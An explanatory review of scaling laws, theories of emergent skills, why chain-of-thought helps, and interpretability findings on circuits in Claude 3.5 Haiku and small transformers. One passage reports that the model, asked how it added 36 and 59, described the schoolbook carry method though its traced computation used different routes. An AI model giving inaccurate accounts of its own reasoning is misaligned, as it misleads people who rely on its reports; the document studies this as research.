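Scaling laws are the best-established quantitative results about pretraining loss. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Kaplan reported, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that the loss falls as a power of model size, of data and of computing power. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a fuller formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

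loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss on their text, and the other terms measure the loss added by using too small a model or training on too little data. If N and D both grow tenfold, each of these terms falls by about half. Developers use such formulas to decide how to divide their computing power between a larger model and more data.

Under a power law, if developers increase size and data by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by less each year, so a single scaling law would not predict the acceleration of 2026. But a scaling law describes a fixed way of training, and better methods or data can lower the whole curve. Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power. OpenAI's record shows the loss by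 date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against computing power, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

The formula has no term for abilities. There are several theories about how the smooth fall in average loss relates to the particular skills a model gains.

### Learning skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. In their model, networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law, so the skill ranked k-th by frequency helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α).

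The scaling law then follows by addition. Suppose a model has learned the first n skills, and that lacking a skill costs a fixed amount of extra loss on every token where the skill would help. The remaining extra loss is the sum of all the frequencies beyond rank n:

extra loss ∝ 1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α)

If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size, N, and the extra loss falls as 1/N^α. The average loss falls smoothly because it adds up thousands of small jumps. This would explain how a model can acquire an ability abruptly without a sudden drop in its overall loss.

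Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem made of many subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a few particular positions in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, and the researchers chose how often each subtask appeared. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, but their average loss followed a power law. The researchers then looked for skills in a small Pythia model by grouping tokens that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. One group continued numbered sequences. Another consisted of line breaks in fixed-width text, and predicting these is the skill that Gurnee and colleagues later traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These groups make the idea plausible for language, but the researchers found them in a finished model and did not predict them in advance.

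The theory also predicts that if a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), where α is the exponent for model size. The data exponent should therefore always be smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.34 for size, which gives a prediction of 0.25 for data, not far from the 0.28 they found. But when Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in 2024, they obtained 0.35 for size and a larger exponent, 0.37, for data. The OpenAI study of 2020 also found a larger exponent for data. The simple form of the theory therefore doesn't fit these language models well.

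A power law also does not show that separate skills exist. In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan derived one without invoking skills or jumps. They treated a network as an approximation to a smooth function, and the exponent they derived depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary.

Later work developed the theory using tasks that researchers control. In 2024 Nam and colleagues solved a simplified mathematical model of the zeros-and-ones problem. With one fitted parameter, the model reproduced the times at which a real two-layer network learned several of the skills. In 2025 Michaud and colleagues studied artificial tasks in which some skills build on others. Networks sometimes learned a narrow skill much faster from broad training data, because the data also taught the simpler skills that the narrow one depended on. In such cases, frequency alone doesn't determine the order in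 which skills are learned. Multi-step reasoning probably depends on other skills in this way, so ranking skills by frequency is unlikely to predict when it appears.

### Combining skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal approached the question through combinations of skills in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, also from 2023. They assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, that questions about the text can test whether a model understands it, and that the rate of wrong answers falls along with the part of the loss that training can still remove.

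If a model fails on a share θ of the pieces, it fails on at most 2θ of the joined pieces made by combining two at random, because it fails on a joined piece only if it fails on at least one half. Each joined piece draws on skills from both halves, so it also tests pairs of skills. A larger model that halves θ therefore handles random pairs of skills about as well as the smaller model handled single skills. The same argument works for groups of three or more. Since a tenfold increase in size and data roughly halves the removable loss, each such increase would double the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence.

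A model can't have practised most of these combinations. 10,000 skills can form about 8 × 10^17 groups of five, roughly 150,000 times the number of tokens in the main training stage of Olmo 3's larger base model. If the theory is right, models can fulfil requests unlike anything in their training data because they learned the skills separately.

Arora, Goyal and colleagues built a test for this called Skill-Mix. Several skills, such as metaphor or a form of logical inference, are drawn at random from a list of about 100, and a chatbot has to write a few sentences on a given topic that use all of them. GPT-4 often managed five, and the researchers calculated that most of those combinations of skills and topics could not have appeared in its training data. In a 2024 follow-up, they fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills, and the models also got better at combining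 four or five.

These results support the claim that models can combine skills in new ways. They are weaker evidence for the link to pretraining loss, because the follow-up improved the models through further training, not by using a larger base model. The assumption of random mixing is also doubtful for reasoning, because a proof uses its steps in a particular order, and someone who knows every step may still not find that order.

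### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues directly examined the link between pretraining loss and ability. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data with the same tokenizer, and compared their scores on 12 sets of test questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when a small model had trained for a long time and a large one only briefly. On the MMLU exam and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The thresholds remained when the researchers used smoother scores, including the Brier score, so the scoring rule alone did not create them.

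Combined with a scaling law, a loss threshold explains why an ability appears at a particular size. If data is plentiful, the loss is E + A/N^α, where E is the unavoidable part and A is a constant. The ability appears when this equals the threshold T:

size at which the ability appears = (A/(T − E))^(1/α)

Better data or a better design lowers the loss of a model of any given size, so abilities appear in smaller models. That may be why a PaLM model could do some tasks that a larger GPT-3 model could not.

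Models with equal pretraining loss do not always get equal scores. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu and colleagues had already trained models on simplified data until their losses matched, and the larger models still did better on later tasks. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts to predict test scores from loss and found a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 does not contradict Du and colleagues' finding, because they studied base models and o3 has been through extensive reinforcement learning.

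A loss threshold also applies only to the text and tokenizer used to measure it. The value of 2.2 comes from a mixture of English and Chinese text, and nobody can convert it into a loss on OpenAI's code, where even GPT-3.5 had a loss below 1. Du and colleagues found the threshold by observing models cross it, and there is no explanation of why it is 2.2.

### Which ability comes next

OpenAI's thresholds have the same weakness. The post suggests that further transformative abilities will appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but Aubard reports that Pachocki does not know which ones. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the curve. Even the past thresholds are imprecise. In 2022, before GPT-4's release, Wei and colleagues found that prompting for a chain of thought helped some large models. The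 model that produced new mathematics had presumably also had extensive reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether a loss of 0.76 was necessary or sufficient.

The general theory of deep learning does not yet fill this gap. Simon, Michaud and colleagues count scaling laws among the simple empirical laws that a future theory should explain, and compare them with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Hooke's law of springs. Such laws already help developers allocate computing power, and related work lets them carry some training settings over from small models to large ones. But Simon and colleagues still list deriving scaling laws from first principles as an open problem, and they expect the theory to describe mainly coarse averages. They also note that researchers lack a simple description of the data. Without one, it is hard to say which skills remain to be learned, how often each would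 help, and which depend on others.

A real forecast would name an ability, a test and a loss before any model reached that loss. Researchers could separate the effect of pretraining by giving base models with different losses the same post-training and comparing them on that test. OpenAI's internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the rate METR measured for that year, a successor would reach 0.70 in less than three months.

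## Why writing out steps improves answers

Chains of thought improved models' answers before developers trained reasoning models such as o3 to write them. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM eight solved problems before each question from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. When the solved problems included only the answers, the largest PaLM model got 17.9% of the questions right. When they also included the steps, the model wrote steps of its own and got 56.9% right.

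| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The smallest models did slightly worse when they wrote out steps. Writing out steps already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters, below the threshold of about 100 billion in Wei's list of emergent abilities.

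The gain also depended on the problem. On questions that need a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without written steps. On a set that needs several operations, writing out the steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Further tests with the largest LaMDA model ruled out some simple explanations. If the steps only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, examples with the steps after the answer might have worked too, but with those the model scored 6.1%, no better than with no steps. A row of dots in place of the steps did not help either. When the model wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. In one question, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation was 4 + 20 × 0.25, which mixes up minutes and points. When it wrote sentences, it worked out 4 points, then 5, and then a total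 of 9.

### How much serial work fits into one pass

A transformer can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent calculations the model can do in sequence in one pass. A wider model can do more in parallel but has the same limit. When a model writes an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, and another full pass can build on it.

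Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone keeps swapping the cups in two positions.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D B E A |

A model tracking objects through a series of swaps can write out the arrangement after each one. It then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, so the thousandth step is no harder than the first. If it answers immediately, it has to combine all the swaps in one pass, and counting them doesn't help because their order matters. Tracking which side of a coin faces up as people turn it over is easier, because only the number of turns matters, and a model can count them in parallel if its internal numbers are precise enough.

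A model can partly get around this by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 swaps to ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series, so a model with a fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough series unless a better shortcut exists.

### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists widely believe that no such shortcut exists. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class NC¹ allows circuits whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, this tracking problem lies outside TC⁰. Under realistic limits on numerical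 precision, everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies inside TC⁰.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to school mathematics. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, they proved that a transformer of any fixed depth can't solve long enough arithmetic expressions or large enough systems of linear equations in one pass, unless its width grows faster than every power of the input length. They also proved that a five-layer transformer whose width doesn't depend on the expression's length can solve the arithmetic problems by simplifying the expression one operation at a time, and that four layers are enough for the equations. The proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime so that each number fits in a single token.

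Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much writing out steps adds, depending on the number of steps, for an input of n tokens in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory, a small extension |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
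| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the table hold for standard transformers. The proofs that a transformer can reach the last two levels also assume idealised attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the vectors between layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result with a simple construction in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Any circuit with T gates can become a chain of thought with about T tokens, each the output of one gate. Each token's position encodes which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches those inputs, and the feed-forward network computes the output. The construction may use different parameters for each input length, so it shows that a suitable network exists for each length, but not that one network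 works for all lengths.

The proof also explains why a very short chain adds little. If every written token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A wide enough network can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so it gains nothing from writing the tokens in order. A chain of a thousand tokens has far too many versions to check this way.

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, but GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps. The largest PaLM model has 118 layers, so depth alone can't explain why it got most of these problems wrong in one pass. The theorems also prove that suitable parameters exist without showing that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal say their results do not imply that models learn to use intermediate steps well.

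### Whether training finds the solution

Small experiments show that transformers can learn to solve problems step by step when the training data contain the steps. Feng and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on four tasks, including arithmetic and linear equations, with a million examples of each. Three-layer models that learned from worked solutions were almost perfect on all four, even though the solution to a set of linear equations with five unknowns ran to about 500 tokens. Models that learned only from questions and answers mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers. The step-by-step arithmetic model also did well on expressions with 16 to 18 operations after training on at most 15, so it had not simply memorised solutions of a familiar length.

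Worked solutions give a model more serial computation when it answers and more information during training. Li and colleagues separated these effects by training models on rearrangements of five objects. One model learned to give only the final answer. Another learned to write every intermediate arrangement and then read it back. A third had to predict the same arrangements as it went through the input but could not read its predictions back, so it received the extra information without the extra serial computation. Only the model that wrote its steps solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. On sums that wrap around at seven, which don't require serial work, the third model did well at moderate lengths.

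Steps also provide extra information that can make a solution much easier to find. In a subtask like those of Michaud and colleagues, with four relevant digits in a string of 32, a model that isn't told which digits matter faces 35,960 possible sets of four. Every wrong set is uncorrelated with the answer, so getting three of the four digits right gives no sign of progress. If the training data also show the result for the first two digits, the model can find that pair among only 496, and then build on it. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a general version of this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). Training on a finite set of examples needs very many updates without intermediate results, but their one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update when the data include correct ones.

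In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), Nirmit Joshi and colleagues showed that the number of training problems a model needs does not have to grow with the length of the chain. The model applies the same rule each time it produces a token, so every step of a worked solution is another example of that rule. This helps explain how a model could learn long solutions from a moderate amount of data. But the strongest results about learning assume that the training data includes correct steps, and a base model sees these only where people wrote them down.

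### Connecting facts that never appeared together

Written steps can also help with questions that need hardly any serial computation. Encyclopaedia articles about France name its capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few texts discuss the climate of "France's capital" in those words. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that a chain of thought helps because training text is local, meaning that each document covers a few closely related things, and the steps connect facts from different documents.

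If A affects C only through B, probability theory gives the connection exactly:

P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + P(not B given A) × P(C given not B)

Suppose a model has read texts about which towns have mild winters, and others about where palm trees grow, but none that mention both palms and the coast. In these invented figures, 90% of coastal towns and 30% of inland towns have mild winters. Palms grow in 80% of towns with mild winters and 10% of the others. The chance that a coastal town has palms is then:

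0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

A model that answers directly has seen no examples that mention both the coast and palms, so it may fall back on how common palms are across all towns, which is about 44% if 30% of towns are on the coast. A model that first writes whether the winters are mild can use two relationships that it has seen often. A single chain of thought gives 80% if the model writes that the winters are mild and 10% if it writes that they aren't, but the average over many chains approaches 73%.

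Prystawski and colleagues proved that writing out steps reduces this kind of error in a simplified setting, where the model has seen only neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables. They then tested the idea on ten-layer transformers. They built artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others, and trained each model on a million short texts, each listing the values of a few variables. They kept the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs from appearing in the same text, then asked the models about those pairs.

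When each training text covered variables that influenced one another, models that first wrote the values of other variables gave much better estimates than models that answered directly. The models chose useful variables about as well as the researchers did. Writing the values of irrelevant variables did not help, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit. Writing out steps gave no substantial benefit when each text covered almost all the variables. When the texts grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the models did not learn reliable relationships that they could connect in steps.

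Direct answers were almost perfect for related pairs that had appeared together in local texts. When models trained on local texts wrote out steps, they gave accurate estimates after about 120 million tokens of training. A model trained on texts that presented nearly everything together needed more than three times as much training to do as well with direct answers. Prystawski and colleagues think their account applies best when a model writes steps without worked examples in the prompt, so it explains the PaLM result less directly. Their artificial worlds also contain only simple facts, with no formulas or general rules.

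### Documents that show a procedure

To solve an equation, a model has to know a method, not just join two facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Laura Ruis and colleagues, 2024) examines where such methods come from. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document raised or lowered the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. They studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' pretraining data. They compared factual questions with questions on simple arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations.

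For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematics, a document that influenced one slope question often had a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. The most influential documents rarely contained the answers or the intermediate results. Many instead showed how to do the calculation, for instance with a formula or code.

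This makes it unlikely that the models were retrieving stored solutions. It also separates arithmetic from the example of France's capital, where some document states each step as a fact. But influence functions are approximations, and the sample was a small part of the training data, so an answer could have appeared in documents the researchers did not examine. A stronger test would remove the documents that show a procedure, retrain the model and check whether it can still carry out the steps.

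### Which explanation applies to which problem

The experiments with small transformers show that extra computation and local training data are both causes. In the artificial worlds of Prystawski and colleagues, the benefit of steps depended on the training texts even though the network and the questions stayed the same, so a shortage of layers can't explain the difference. Feng and colleagues gave the models they trained to answer directly the answer to every training question, so the difficulty there lay in computing the answer in one pass or in learning how to, rather than in questions and answers never appearing together.

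Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes when a large language model solves ordinary word problems. Researchers could train models with the same data and number of parameters but different numbers of layers. If lack of depth is the main problem, writing out steps should help the shallow models more, and the difference should grow with the number of dependent operations. They could also fine-tune a model on many questions with direct answers. If steps mainly make up for missing combinations in the training data, their benefit should then shrink. The causes may well differ from task to task. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 300 papers, concluded that reasoning in language models is a family of behaviours rather than a single ability, and that model size, the task and the training signal shape these behaviours.

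### How long the chain should be

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but creates more chances for a slip. In an invented example, a problem consists of 24 small operations, which a model can group into equal steps. Every step has a 1% chance of a slip, plus an added chance of error from combining operations. This added chance is the square of the number of operations in the step, multiplied by 0.1% for a weaker model and 0.025% for a stronger one.

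| Steps | Operations in each | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 41% | 85% |
| 2 | 12 | 72% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 93% |
| 8 | 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 24 | 1 | 77% | 78% |

Both models do best at a medium length, and the stronger one needs fewer steps because it can safely do more in each. Yuyang Wu and colleagues reported the same pattern in *When More is Less* (2025), using theory and experiments. Accuracy rose and then fell as chains got longer, and the best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

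Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, explain the best length for a chain of thought by comparing the chain with the training of a network. They treat each step as a move through a continuous space of meanings towards a correct solution. A chain that is too short resembles a model that has learned too little from its data (underfitting), and one that is too long resembles a model that has fitted its data too closely (overfitting). The comparison gives a reason why a best length should exist. But developers can't yet use it to work out how long the chain for a given question should be, because it depends on quantities such as the distance to the nearest correct solution, which Gan and colleagues describe as theoretical tools rather than computable values.

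*Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes a method for shortening chains of thought without a theory of the best length. The method splits a model's chain of thought at paragraph breaks and looks for points where the text already contains enough to support the answer. From those points it generates shorter continuations that still reach the correct answer, and it trains the model to prefer them.

### Why small models gained little in 2022

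If writing out steps helped only by adding computation, small models should gain the most, because they have the fewest layers. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer models with only a few million parameters, and these were nearly perfect when they wrote out steps. The small models of 2022 were therefore large enough to do the computation but had not learned to write correct steps.

Errors compound over the steps of a solution just as they do over the tokens of an answer. If a problem takes four steps, PaLM's scores with steps would imply the following probability, p, that each step is right:

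8 billion parameters: 4.1% correct, so p = 45%

62 billion parameters: 29.9% correct, so p = 74%

540 billion parameters: 56.9% correct, so p = 87%

The smallest model got 4.9% of problems right without writing out steps, so writing them out would have helped only if it got each step right more than 47% of the time. This calculation is rough because GSM8K problems differ in length and errors are not independent. But accuracy on single steps improves fairly steadily in these figures, so part of the apparent threshold may come from the scoring, as with addition.

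Wei and colleagues also read what the models wrote. Small models produced fluent but illogical steps, made arithmetic mistakes, and often repeated themselves without reaching an answer. They failed even at tasks such as joining the last letters of a person's first name and surname, where the examples showed the exact procedure and only the names changed. Of 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, 20 contained errors in interpreting the question and 18 left out a step. The largest PaLM model corrected a substantial share of both kinds of error.

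PaLM's largest model was both bigger and more heavily trained, so these results can't show that size itself was necessary. Later models suggest it was not, since the open reasoning models Ivanov compared start at 8 billion parameters, the size at which writing out steps slightly lowered PaLM's score.

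## What has been found inside models that add numbers and chain facts

Even a model that writes out its steps produces each token in one pass through its layers, and the written text doesn't show what happens during that pass. To explain it, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components in the network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### How researchers trace a circuit

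Most neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This complicates studying them, though they are the obvious components to study. Two neurons can represent three concepts that rarely occur together if one concept activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both.

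Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. People label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a set of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which about 235 are active on an average token. They replace the feed-forward networks with these features, keep the original attention layers, and call the result a replacement model.

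For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences later ones:

influence of feature A on feature B = activity of A × weight of the connection from A to B

The input to B is the sum of these influences, and B becomes active if that sum passes a threshold. In an invented example, "Texas" contributes 1.2 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", "capital" contributes another 1.2, and the threshold is 2. Neither is enough alone, but their total of 2.4 activates the feature. To make the influences add up exactly, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term for what the features don't reproduce. A graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the weak ones, and researchers group similar features by hand.

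The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Copying what came next

The best-known circuit is older than this method and consists of whole attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a tokenizer splits the surname Dursley into "Durs" and "ley". When the name first appears, a head in an early layer adds information about each token to the vector for the next token, so the vector for "ley" records that "Durs" came before it. When "Durs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that record and raises the probability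 that "ley" comes next. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Models with one layer developed neither the heads nor the improvement, because the procedure needs two heads in sequence. After the change, models predicted repeated phrases better but did worse when a word that had appeared earlier was followed by something new. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and the loss on "Potter" went up.

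The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would help with many things. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design so that a single layer could carry out the procedure. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query with a vector for each earlier token, called its key. In the changed design, a head could mix in the key of the token before:

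new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

Training chose s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. One-layer models now improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before.

They also removed heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of a longer text. They tested more than 50,000 removals across 34 models, but none in the largest models, and they call their evidence for those models correlational.

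Later work narrowed the claim. Learning a task from a few solved examples, as GPT-3 did with addition, is a different ability from predicting long texts better. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". The two kinds of head are distinct, though correlated. In models of up to about 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads started training as induction heads, so induction may be a step towards the more general ability.

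### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital. It writes no intermediate step, so the answer alone doesn't show which it did.

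In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". Changing the features in the original model had the effects that this predicts:

| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
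| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and inserted them into the Dallas prompt. The model then answered with California's capital. This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because we wouldn't expect that answer from a model that had only memorised the sentence. When they inserted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to make the features stronger to change the answer.

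The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route, though this is less certain. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on LessWrong, tested the same kind of replacement network on a small, known logical circuit. The replacement network sometimes replaced a chain of steps with several one-step connections that gave the same output, and the pressure to keep few features active encouraged this. Such an error would tend to hide the Texas step rather than create a false one, but it could make the shortcut look stronger than it is.

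*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that intermediate results like "Texas" have a special role. It describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with, among a much larger amount of automatic processing. The researchers identified these representations by measuring each one's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), once "France" is active in this set, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the set, Claude still conversed fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls higher-order cognitive functions.

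### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

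In the schoolbook method, you can't finish adding the tens until you know whether to carry a 1. The estimate makes this unnecessary because it already includes the whole of both numbers, and it can be off by up to four without changing the answer. A larger error could produce the same wrong answer as forgetting to carry. If the estimate were 88, for example, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. GPT-3 often made mistakes of this kind. Nobody has traced its circuits, and the mistakes alone don't show that it was using the schoolbook method.

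When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which is what the two routes would give if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is not exact. When they suppressed the features for approximate size, the last-digit route still worked.

They can also explain why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. Suppose that a feature's input is the sum of a contribution u from the first number and a contribution v from the second. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the contributions obey this equation:

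[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have the wrong sums. So no feature can detect a sum in one step. The model first needs features for particular pairs, like entries in an addition table, and then features that collect all the pairs with the same sum.

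The model also uses its addition table outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in the citation of a journal article from volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, or 1959 plus 36. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". That description fits the two routes, but these heuristics are general enough to also work in text that contains no explicit sum.

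When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. It therefore gives the standard explanation without having access to its own method.

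### Planning before the first written step

A problem with several steps also requires choosing which steps to take. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics. They generated problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and kept the calculations easy by using arithmetic that wraps around at 23. One set of problems had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, even ignoring numbers and names, so a model with about 100 million parameters could not have memorised them. The model solved about 99% of problems as long as those in training, which took up to 21 operations, and about 80% of the hardest problems, which took up to 32.

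The solutions were also almost always as short as possible. If X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X and Y is X + 2, the model would leave out E when asked for Y, because Y doesn't depend on it. To find out when the model determines which quantities it needs, Ye and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from the model's internal vectors. By the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe could identify the quantities the solution needed with at least 95% accuracy on ordinary test problems. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so the information came mostly from the model's training.

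The model also worked out which quantities depended on which others before it had seen the question, including many that the solution would never use. Its training solutions contained only the necessary steps, so Ye and colleagues see this as early evidence that a model can learn skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data. It could also be a by-product of putting the question at the end of each problem, since working out all the dependencies in advance would prepare the model for any question.

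The probe could predict some mistakes before the model made them. Ye and colleagues generated problems and then changed the question, which sometimes led the model to calculate quantities it didn't need. On the harder problems, the probe had already classified about 80% of these quantities as necessary. When the model made a real error, it often tried to calculate a quantity before it had the inputs, and in about 40% of these cases the probe had marked that quantity as ready to calculate. These mistakes were therefore not due only to chance in choosing the next token.

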